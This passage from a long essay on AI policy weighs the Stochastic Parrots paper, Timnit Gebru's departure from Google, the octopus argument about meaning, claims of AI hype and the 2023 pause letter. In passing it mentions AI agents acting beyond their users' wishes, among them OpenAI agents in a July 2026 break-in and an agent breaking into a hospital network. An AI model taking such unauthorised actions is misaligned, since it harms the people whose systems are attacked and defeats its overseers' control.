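Models trained on such text are also biased, in a way that ordinary tests can miss. In a 2024 *Nature* study, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues paired tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English, then asked language models, including GPT-4, to describe the writer, without mentioning race. The models linked African American English to less prestigious jobs and to worse stereotypes than psychologists had ever recorded in people. When judging an imaginary defendant from a single tweet, they convicted 68.7%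 of those who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard American English. In imaginary murder cases, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second.

Courts do not decide cases from tweets, so these percentages do not measure harm to anyone. More worryingly, the newer models gave mostly favourable descriptions of Black people when the researchers asked about them directly. Developers had used human feedback to train away open prejudice, but covert prejudice remained. Bender and colleagues had warned that an audit can find only the biases its designers know to look for, and a test that named racial groups would have missed this one.

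Follow-up work has found similar problems elsewhere. In 2024, Eve Fleisig and colleagues compared ChatGPT's replies to ten varieties of English, and native speakers rated the replies to non-standard varieties as more stereotyping, demeaning and condescending. In 2025, Minh Duc Bui and colleagues found that language models were prejudiced against speakers of German dialects. Telling the models that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing them dialect writing did, so open prejudice remained in these models. Hiring studies are less consistent. Jiafu An and colleagues reported in 2025 that five leading models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men but gave Black men lower ones. Newer models have since replaced most of those in these studies, and the size of the gaps may well have changed.

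The claim that models would be biased has therefore held, but its explanation needs revising because web text is only one source of the bias. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with American opinion polls in 2023 and found that human feedback had moved the answers towards those of liberal, well-educated and well-off people. The critics' word for the dominant views, "hegemonic", could apply to these people as easily as to young men on Reddit, which makes the claim hard to refute. Bender and colleagues also wrote that white supremacist views were more common in the training data than in the population. They inferred this from who uses the internet and how sites moderate their users, but did not measure it.

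"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also wrongly predicted that models would lock in outdated social attitudes because retraining would cost too much for even large companies to do often. Developers now release new models several times a year and connect them to web search.

### Datasets too large to document

Bender and colleagues used the term "documentation debt" for the undocumented data that builds up when developers collect more than they can describe. Without a description of the data, nobody can trace a model's fault to its source or hold anyone responsible for it. They proposed that developers budget for documentation at the start and collect only as much data as that budget would cover.

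Dodge's team documented much of C4 after the fact, with software and a modest academic budget. In August 2023 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released a three-trillion-token dataset called Dolma and explained where the text came from and how the institute had filtered it. Size therefore makes documentation harder but not impossible. The larger obstacle is that companies choose not to publish. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the weakest areas. Gebru still named poor documentation among the field's failings when she spoke to Satyanarayana in June. The case for regulation is stronger because the main obstacle is companies' choice rather than the size of the datasets, and a law can compel companies to disclose what they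 are able to document.

A more technical warning held up well. Bender and colleagues noted that people could extract personal information from a model's training data, and that larger models were more vulnerable. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on ChatGPT queries and recovered more than 10,000 passages that the model had memorised word for word, some containing names and contact details.

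### Fluent text with no one accountable for it

When people read, they imagine a writer who means something and can answer for it. Bender and colleagues argued that readers would do the same with a model's output, although nobody had meant it. Their example of the harm was a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his Arabic post, "good morning", into Hebrew as "attack them". The officers might have questioned a less fluent translation.

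Later cases support the warning. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented, and courts in many countries have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings. The warning does not depend on the separate dispute over whether models grasp meaning, because an invented citation can harm a client either way.

The claim that nobody is accountable for such text needs qualifying, because ordinary law can often hold a company responsible for it. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about refunds, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. The user of a freely downloadable model, however, might have nobody to sue.

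Bender and colleagues used their strongest language about systems that imitate people, which they said risked "extreme harms". In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The lawsuit does not prove that ChatGPT caused his death, but few people in 2021 were warning about this sort of danger. Other predictions in the paper are too vague to judge. Bender and colleagues said that models could help extremists recruit and that research on large models took effort away from better approaches, but they did not say how much of either to expect. Judging the second claim would also require knowing what would have come of research that nobody did.

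"Stochastic Parrots" made most of its recommendations to researchers. It asked them to report energy use, choose training data deliberately, consult the people a system might harm, and hold "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. It mentioned government mainly when asking whether policy could regulate the use of language models. If Google had not tried to stop the paper, other scholars might have read it, but few lawmakers would have heard of it.

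### How Gebru left Google

In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Simonite (2021) traces the paper to September 2020, when 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of language models. Nobody had invited Gebru's team. Gebru wrote to Bender that month, and they recruited Mitchell, three others from the Google team and Angelina McMillan-Major, Bender's student. When she told Dean about the draft, he replied that he would learn from reading it. One academic who saw the submitted version called it "middle of the road".

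In late November Megan Kacholia, a Google research executive, ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors, and gave her about a week to do so. Kacholia also sent a list of objections to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, and told him to read it to Gebru but not to hand it over. By Gebru's account, one objection was that the paper was too gloomy, and another was that Google had designed its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she might revise the paper.

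On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she offered Kacholia to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for the future. Otherwise she would leave once she had had time to prepare her team. She sent the second to a mailing list for women in Google's AI lab and their allies. In it she told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody held managers to account, and accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Platformer published the second email in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

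Kacholia answered the next day. She refused the conditions, said that Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed, and criticised the second email as unfit for a Google manager. Google has said ever since that it accepted a resignation, while Gebru says it fired her. The two sides agree on most of what happened, and the facts favour Gebru's view that it was a dismissal. She had made a conditional offer to leave at a later date, but Google chose the date itself and gave her conduct as a reason.

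Dean explained the decision to staff in an email that Platformer also printed. He said the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks' notice, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. He also said the paper ignored research on more efficient models and on reducing bias, and so "didn't meet our bar for publication".

The complaint about timing may be true, but it seems a weak reason for what followed. Gebru said that she had told the company's press and policy staff about the project before she began writing, and had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers. Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher at Google, said that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive disclosures and never for their coverage of the literature. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found 128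 references in the draft, including some to work on smaller models and on measuring bias. Dean's objection about energy had some merit, as Patterson's correction later showed, but authors normally answer such objections by revising the paper, which Gebru had offered to do. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

The paper appeared in March 2021 with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and the three other Google contributors left off. Bender (2022) named them as Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, the slides for a later talk.

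### The petition, Congress and Mitchell

By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). The next day Hanna, who later joined Gebru at DAIR, sent Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter from Gebru's former team. The team wanted Google to offer Gebru a more senior job and asked Dean and Kacholia to apologise, Fortune (2020) reported. They also insisted that ethics researchers must be free to "contest the company's short-term interests".

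Also on 16 December, Representative Yvette Clarke, Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress wrote publicly to Pichai. They asked how he planned to review the firing and what rules governed the publication of research at Google. The letter could not compel the company to act. Five Democratic senators later asked Google to audit its racial equity record, The Hill reported in *Senate Democrats urge Google to conduct racial equity audit*.

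Pichai promised a review. In February 2021 he told staff that Google would tie executives' assessments to diversity goals and hire more human resources staff, and Dean apologized for how he had handled Gebru's exit, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried. These changes addressed her complaints about the workplace but did little for a researcher who wanted to publish work the company disliked.

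Google fired Mitchell the same day. It had suspended her in January after she used a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company accused her of removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Because Google gave a security breach as its reason, her case is weaker evidence than Gebru's that the company suppressed research, but her firing removed the ethics team's other leader.

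### Can companies be the main source of evidence about their own products?

People who write about AI policy quickly made the episode their standard example of why governments can't rely on AI companies' research. Brookings pointed out that a company's own ethicists are sometimes the only people able to check its systems, and asked who could do this if someone of Gebru's standing could not. Tabitha Goldstaub, who chaired the UK government's AI council, called the case "another example" of the need for independent, publicly funded research, as Silicon UK's *Support Grows For ‘Fired’ Google AI Expert* reported. Gebru told MIT Sloan that once a company censors research, the papers it publishes become "more like propaganda".

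Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics, and had asked authors on at least three occasions to avoid presenting its technology negatively. This is more useful evidence of how Google treated research than Gebru's dismissal, because the review also applied to people who hadn't quarrelled with anyone. Her dismissal alone could have been the result of a personal quarrel. Some colleagues thought her needlessly confrontational, and Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper or why.

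Companies can still publish accurate research. Gebru's team at Google persuaded the Gmail team to stop suggesting "he" in replies about engineers, and helped convince the company to limit its face recognition service to identifying public figures for media customers. While at Microsoft, Gebru had published Gender Shades, which criticised Microsoft's own product, and her lab had promoted the press coverage. Energy research depends even more on company staff. Google corrected Strubell's figure, and the best numbers for energy per query still come from the firms that run the models.

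Outsiders can't see what a company has held back. Google's median of 0.24 watt-hours may be accurate, but a government planning power supplies needs the mean and the number of requests, and the company decides whether to publish those. Universities are only a partial remedy. The Grey Hoodie Project, a 2020 study that compared technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's, found that most AI faculty who disclosed their funding at four leading universities had taken money from large technology firms.

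### DAIR and its funders

Gebru responded by founding her own institute, DAIR. Its announcement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), appeared on 2 December 2021, a year to the day after she left Google. DAIR began with $3.7 million from the MacArthur, Ford and Rockefeller foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation, according to The Washington Post. The MacArthur Foundation has given it $2.25 million since 2023, and in May 2026 it received $500,000 from Humanity AI, a fund run jointly by ten foundations. These sums are small for AI research. The $3.7 million would have paid for about a twentieth of the computing used to train GPT-4.

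DAIR doesn't try to build models of that kind. In an early project, researchers used aerial images to study segregation in South Africa. According to Tech Brew (2021), they found that most vacant land in one region with many poor residents became housing for the wealthy between 2011 and 2017. DAIR has also joined African partners in the Huniki Federation, whose members build translation and speech tools for languages such as Twi, Amharic and isiZulu. One partner, Lesan, pays speakers of Tigrinya dialects for their expertise and collects text that is not online.

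Lesan's careful data collection is close to what the Stochastic Parrots paper recommended, so its results test that advice. The MacArthur Foundation says Lesan's system has outperformed those of Google and Microsoft in Amharic and Tigrinya. The foundation gives no figures or date, and it funds DAIR, so it has an interest in DAIR's success. If the result is right, careful collection can matter more than quantity for languages with little text on the web, but it would not show that the same method could produce a general-purpose system.

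Gebru has spoken openly about the risks of foundation money, writing in *The Guardian* that the technology leaders who push out people like her also control large philanthropies. She added that offending a possible funder would put her colleagues' jobs at risk as well as her own. Tech Brew reported that, for this reason, DAIR planned to earn more from consulting, though consultants also depend on their clients.

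Foundation money also creates dependence, but none of DAIR's main funders sells language models, so they have no product to protect from its findings. MacArthur's money is for general running costs and flexible use, so the foundation does not choose each project. Bias is more likely in what DAIR studies. Its funders support it because they believe AI harms marginalised people, and DAIR might struggle to renew its grants if it kept finding those harms to be small.

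DAIR also has fewer independent backers than a list of its grants suggests. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists Ford, MacArthur and Kapor, which all helped to launch DAIR, among the ten foundations behind the Humanity AI fund. The fund gave AI Now the same amount as DAIR in that round, so two of the best-known critical institutes now rely partly on the same few foundations. The Mozilla Foundation, whose Firefox browser earns most of its income from a search deal with Google, is also a member of the fund.

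## The claim that language models are overhyped

Critics of AI hype argue that language models do not understand what they write, that companies overstate what the models can do, that marketing terms mislead policymakers, and that AI systems cause harm whether or not they work well. Each claim needs its own evidence, and someone can accept one while rejecting the others. By the end of 2026, the claim about harm had held up best and the claim about what the models can do had held up worst.

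### The octopus argument

Bender set out the claim about understanding in July 2020, a few months before she and Gebru started on the Stochastic Parrots paper. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) complained that researchers routinely described models such as BERT as "understanding" text. Their argument depends on a few definitions. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to convey or achieve, such as getting somebody to open a window, and it always concerns something outside language. Meaning is the relation between form and intent, which Bender and Koller write as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that people can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means getting from e to the right i.

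They then reason as follows:

1. Meaning connects expressions to things outside language.
2. A language model learns only by predicting text, so its training data contain expressions but nothing that they connect to.
3. Expressions alone, in any quantity, do not carry enough information to recover the connections.
4. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning.

The octopus story is meant to make plausible the step about missing information. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages by underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk, which only has to sound coherent. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it replies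 "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that about similar messages, and A takes the reply as sincere. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help.

Bender and Koller added two narrower examples. In one, a model trains on a huge amount of Java code, with no sample inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, it trains on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admitted that these tests were ridiculous, but used them to show that the training data lacked whatever would make the tasks possible.

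One way to read the argument is to treat the story as an illustration. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a blog post from 2020, does this and quotes Bender saying that she wanted to show what was missing from the octopus's input, whether or not it fooled A. On this reading, the conclusion follows almost directly from the definition of meaning. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepts the argument on those terms but points out that it gives no basis for predictions about tasks carried out entirely in text. A translation program that built a detailed model of the world from text and consulted it for every sentence would still be working without meaning in Bender and Koller's sense.

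But Bender and Koller also made predictions about behaviour. They wrote that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and they tried some questions on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Its answer to the bear question was to hold the sticks overhead until your heart stopped. Its completions of "Three plus five equals" were seven, six, ten and five, and one had no number. They argued that this sum was beyond any pure language model. Within months the blogger Gwern Branwen had tried some of the same questions on GPT-3, a larger model also trained only on text. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, after careful prompting, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear.

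The prediction failed because Bender and Koller thought that an octopus with no grasp of meaning would have to memorise a reply to every possible message, which is impossible. They did not allow for a learner that finds the rule behind the messages. A model that has to predict the answers to millions of sums, for example, will do better if it learns to add.

### Three replies

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists reject this definition of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, note that people understand "justice" although they cannot point to it, and "postage stamp" although a country could make its stamps out of glass or track them online. Something is a stamp because of its role, which is that you pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. A model that has learned how stamps relate to payment, letters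 and delivery has therefore learned part of what the word means. Piantadosi and Hill agree that the octopus could not pick a coconut out of a pile of objects, but they count this as one gap in its knowledge among several.

Researchers still disagree about whether language models' outputs have meaning, and no experiment can settle how people should use the word "meaning". *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the critics' conclusion, arguing that words need a speaker with intentions, which models lack. In a 2022 survey, about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense (cited in van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues' textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

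Experiments can test whether text carries enough information about the world, and the best known use the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. They then used probes, small programs that estimate something from a model's internal numbers, to work out what was on each square. The probes were wrong 26.2% of the time on an untrained model and 1.7% of the time on the trained one. When the researchers changed the model's internal board, it predicted moves that were legal on the changed board, so it was using what the probes had found. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different models, found very similar board features in all of them, and called the result a counter-example to Bender and Koller. The counter-example is fair, though an Othello board is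 far simpler than the island in Bender and Koller's thought experiment.

Jin and Rinard's *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023) tested something close to Bender and Koller's Java example. They trained a model on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around a grid, each preceded by five examples of the grid before and after the program runs. The model learned to write correct programs for 92.4% of new tasks. Probes could also recover, with fair accuracy, the robot's position and direction partway through a program, which the training text never showed. However, Bender and Koller had deliberately left inputs and outputs out of their example, because these connect a program to what it does. The study therefore shows that a model can infer a lot from a little of this information, but not whether it could do so without any.

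The photograph example has faced a more direct challenge. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews evidence that systems trained separately on text and on images arrange concepts in similar patterns, so that concepts near "cat" in one tend to be near it in the other. Schnaus and colleagues used only these patterns to match categories of images to words, without any labelled pairs. In a small test with ten categories, their accuracy reached up to 100%. A classifier built the same way correctly labelled 51.1% of the pictures in a standard collection, compared with 10% for guessing. Counting jumping dogs would take more than this, but Bender and Koller had thought that such data contained no information about which words went with which things.

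Other results favour the critics. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had not seen. They then gave it a few examples of gravitational force and asked it to predict the rest. Instead of Newton's law, the model produced a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of data. It had learned shortcuts that worked for predicting orbits and little else. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a similar weakness in GPT-4, which decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Newer reasoning models do much better, though the likelihood of the answer still affects them. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that neither "stochastic parrot" nor "full understander" fits the evidence.

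The reply that matters most for policy is that leading models no longer learn only by predicting text. Developers also train them on images and sound. They have the models attempt maths problems and write programs, check the results automatically, and adjust the models to make successful attempts more likely. Bender and Koller had allowed that a model could conceivably learn meaning from photographs or from records of interaction. They also accepted that unit tests, short programs that check whether other programs work, would give a learner partial access to the meaning of code if its developers equipped it to use them. Developers have since done so on a very large scale. Van Duijn and colleagues add that most feedback from software tools still reaches a model as text, and that they know of no test of whether acting in the world changes its internal representations.

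The octopus thought experiment remains popular. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to explain how training on text differs from the way people learn language, while allowing that some AI systems may have a form of understanding. It is a good teaching example when used this way. The claim that models do not understand is still a respectable position in the philosophy of language, but lawmakers can learn almost nothing from it about what a model will do. Bender and Koller themselves accepted that if a program trained only on text learned to translate accurately, this might show that accurate translation does not require understanding. The same could be said of any success, including breaking into a computer network or proving a theorem.

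### What models could do by late 2026

In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna (2025) argue more broadly that companies oversell nearly everything they call AI. Writing in late 2024, they accept some uses, such as spell-checkers and software that helps radiologists decide which parts of a scan need the closest attention. They think promises of machines that can practically do magic have drawn attention away from these sensible products. The promises they treat as mostly hype include AI lawyers, AI that does science, and self-driving cars, which they describe as "perpetually just around the corner".

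Their examples of failure are real. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model that it said could summarise papers and solve maths problems, and withdrew the public demonstration three days later after scientists showed that it invented citations. In May 2023 a professor in Texas asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' essays, believed its answer and withheld the whole class's grades. But the failures they give dates for in their opening chapter all happened in 2023 or earlier, and the technology was changing quickly. Even their remark about cars was out of date, since by late 2024 Waymo was giving about 150,000 paid rides a week in driverless cars.

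Of the claims dismissed as hype, the claim that AI would soon do science has held up best. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, although the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method. In October OpenAI's system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for any computer. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that the proof was machine-checked. In November the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI. The models could not have copied these proofs from their training text, because nobody had written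 them before.

Progress in ordinary paid work has been almost as fast. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game design and video animation. It measures how often the result is at least as good as what a human professional delivered. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the model scored 41.3% in November 2026, about twice the next best score in the comparison.

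Most people underestimated AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, were furthest off. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, but models reached 94% by September.

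Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In that sense the people selling AI did exaggerate, as the critics say, but sceptical forecasters were further off in the other direction. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, and another judge might have picked different predictions. Forecasters did quite well over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median predictions with results at the end of 2025. The median prediction for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The only large miss was on a hacking test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

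### Where products still fail

A score of 41.3% also means that in nearly six projects out of ten the agent's work was worse than the professional's. A model can prove a famous theorem and still get a client's floor plan wrong, partly because proofs are easy to check. A system that succeeds in only 1% of its attempts has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts, and proof-checking software can pick out a successful one. A shopkeeper who asks a chatbot about employment law gets one answer and has no such software to check it.

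In 2024 The Markup found that New York City's official chatbot for businesses was telling employers they could take their workers' tips and landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts it had justified with a new voice bot, after admitting it had misjudged how many staff it needed. That October the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of a fee of about A$440,000 for a report on the welfare system. Deloitte had used AI in preparing the report, which contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

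Regulators have also caught companies making false claims. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for saying that they used AI in ways they did not. DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed that September to pay $193,000 after the Federal Trade Commission found that it had never tested whether the product worked as well as a human lawyer. The commission also acted against Evolv, which sold AI weapon scanners to schools. A scanner at one school had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. In 2025 the commission acted against Workado, which claimed that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate. In an independent test, the detector scored 53% on general text.

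These cases support a narrower claim than the one in *The AI Con*. Regulators relied on ordinary laws against deceiving customers and investors, and none of these companies had built a leading language model. Many firms that sell products labelled AI exaggerate, and buyers should assume any given product might fail. This doesn't mean the underlying technology is weak. The general claim that companies overstate what the best models can do was wrong by late 2026.

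### The critique of AI vocabulary

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the term "artificial intelligence" to a grant proposal that the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote for a 1956 summer project. They needed a label that would appeal to a funder, cover a mixture of topics and set them apart from the rival field of cybernetics. People now use it for software that predicts the shapes of proteins, plays Go, translates, matches faces and writes text. Bender argues that the single label creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn anything, when these are separate systems built for separate purposes.

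*The AI Con* suggests asking what a product automates. Bender and Hanna distinguish five uses of automation: making decisions about people (such as who gets bail or a loan), sorting things into categories, recommending, converting between formats or languages, and generating text and images. The Consumer Federation of America similarly argues that a chatbot that talks to children needs different rules from an algorithm that sets grocery prices. A legislature that regulates "AI" in general risks writing rules too vague to enforce against either.

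The advice works less well for the largest models. Anthropic's table gives results for a single model on operating a desktop computer, controlling simulated robots, reading charts and completing freelance projects. Bender wrote in January 2026 that the things people call AI are all purpose-built. That was still true of face recognition and protein prediction, but no longer of the systems that most worried lawmakers.

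Bender has also campaigned with Nanna Inie, of the IT University of Copenhagen, against words that make software sound human. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), they object to verbs such as "think", "lie" and "ask" and to roles such as "tutor" and "assistant". They repeat a joke from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 advised a programmer who had named a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" to rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone could still tell that it understood something. Their follow-up, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, suggests replacing "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation", "hallucination" with "undesirable output", and "ChatGPT assisted students" with "the students used ChatGPT".

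The last of these is the best because it names the people responsible. "The algorithm denied her claim" shifts blame away from the insurer that bought the algorithm and chose to rely on it, much as Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot. Officials who write reports and laws could adopt this habit without giving anything up.

Some of the other replacements lose information. "Undesirable output" covers both a rude reply and an invented court case, and a judge needs to know which it was. Bender and Inie propose replacing "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", partly because the acronym is disgusting. This builds a judgment into the name, and "unverified" is wrong when a program has checked the agent's work line by line. They also want people to say what a system is good for instead of what it is good at. But general-purpose models sometimes do things nobody wanted,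 as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 break-in. An official who described those agents only by what people used them for could not describe the danger.

*"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"*, a paper on technical language, explains how marketing terms could mislead policymakers through what it calls "glosslighting". A company gives a familiar word such as "reasoning" a narrow technical definition, benefits from what the public takes the word to mean, and falls back on the definition when someone objects. Bender and Inie cite research in which people expected more of software labelled "artificial intelligence" than of similar software labelled a "decision support system". Names can certainly mislead buyers. In December 2025 California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's ruling that Tesla had broken state law by marketing driver-assistance software as "Autopilot".

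It is plausible that marketing terms mislead legislators, but the evidence so far comes mostly from consumers, and none of it shows that a legislature passed a worse law because of such a term. Legislators also have staff, hear from opponents and often distrust technology companies.

### Harms that do not depend on high ability

Bender and Hanna have good grounds for saying that a system can do serious damage without being sophisticated. In August 2020, after A-level exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, British students received grades from a formula based partly on their schools' past results. The government withdrew the grades after protests. Australia's "robodebt" scheme calculated benefit overpayments by spreading people's annual income evenly across the year. This produced false debts, and the scheme unlawfully demanded money from more than 400,000 people. Neither system was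 near the frontier of AI. Even ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned users' statements into questions, led people to credit it with a mind, which alarmed its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum.

Such harms occur when an institution with power over people uses a system that nobody tested properly and offers no easy way to appeal. Better models don't automatically fix any of that, so the claim still holds after all the progress of 2026, and it would hold even if models understood everything they wrote.

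But the critics sometimes write as though harm came mainly from AI that fails, and their own examples contradict this. *The AI Con* describes apps that teenagers use to turn photographs of classmates into fake nude images, and these apps hurt girls because they work. Software that replaces an illustrator and an agent that breaks into a hospital's network also do harm by working. Blix and Glimmer, who are on the critics' side, have noticed the problem. They write in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* that an AI jobs crisis is already unfolding and that calling things hype is "dangerously inadequate" for understanding it. Their objection resembles Green's.

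### What a wrong estimate costs a policymaker

Bowman worried in 2021 that researchers who understated what AI could do would lose the trust they needed to reduce its present harms. For example, a manager might have watched a program screen job applications quickly and, as far as she can see, well. When a researcher tells her that such programs don't understand language, she stops listening, because she knows that this one is useful. Both of his claims may be right, but she misses the second, which is the one that matters to the applicants, that the program marks down people who write in African American English.

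Underestimating AI also leaves governments unprepared, since those that wait until an ability is beyond dispute will usually act too late. An official who read in October 2025 that the best agent could complete 2.5% of freelance projects might reasonably have put off planning for job losses, but thirteen months later the figure was 41.3%. Retraining schemes, new exam formats and stronger defences for public computer systems all take longer than that to put in place, and the European Union needed about three years to pass its AI Act.

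Believing inflated claims about AI does damage sooner, and mostly to people other than the believers. A city that launches an unreliable chatbot wastes some money and embarrasses itself, but a worker can lose his tips if his employer follows the chatbot's advice. A school that trusts a weapon scanner may cut back on guards. An agency that dismisses experienced staff because a supplier promised that software could do their jobs may not be able to rehire them when the software fails. Officials who believe a company's forecasts may also grant it subsidies or exemptions that are hard to withdraw later.

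A policymaker can guard against both errors because they affect different decisions. When deciding whether to buy or approve a product, she should assume that it doesn't work until the supplier has shown that it does, on cases like hers and with separate results for the groups it might fail. When planning for the next five years, she should assume that abilities now seen only in the best models will become cheap and common. A health department could reject a diagnostic chatbot that failed its own trial this year and, in the same budget, fund a plan for what its clinics will do when one passes.

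## The 2023 pause letter and the claim that extinction talk distracts

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the training of the most powerful AI models. FLI cited the Stochastic Parrots paper in support, but Bender, Gebru and their co-authors objected within days. They thought fears about future machines drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming. Later experiments suggest that such fears don't distract ordinary news readers from present harms, but nobody has properly tested whether they distract lawmakers.

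### The pause letter and the authors' reply

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked every AI lab to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. If the companies did not act quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks to identify synthetic media, outside audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed early, but some other famous signatures, including Xi Jinping's, were fake, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

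The letter began with the claim that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". A footnote to that sentence listed a dozen works, with Stochastic Parrots first. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). But Stochastic Parrots was a poor source, because Bender, Gebru and their co-authors did not endorse the sentence. They had written about models that, in their view, understood nothing, and they blamed the harm on the people who built and used them.

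Others whom FLI had cited disagreed among themselves. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, of the University of Connecticut, had argued that AI could already worsen decisions about climate change and nuclear war, and told Reuters that AI did not need human-level intelligence to do so. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety in California, stood by the letter and thought it sensible to prepare for events that seem unlikely but would be devastating.

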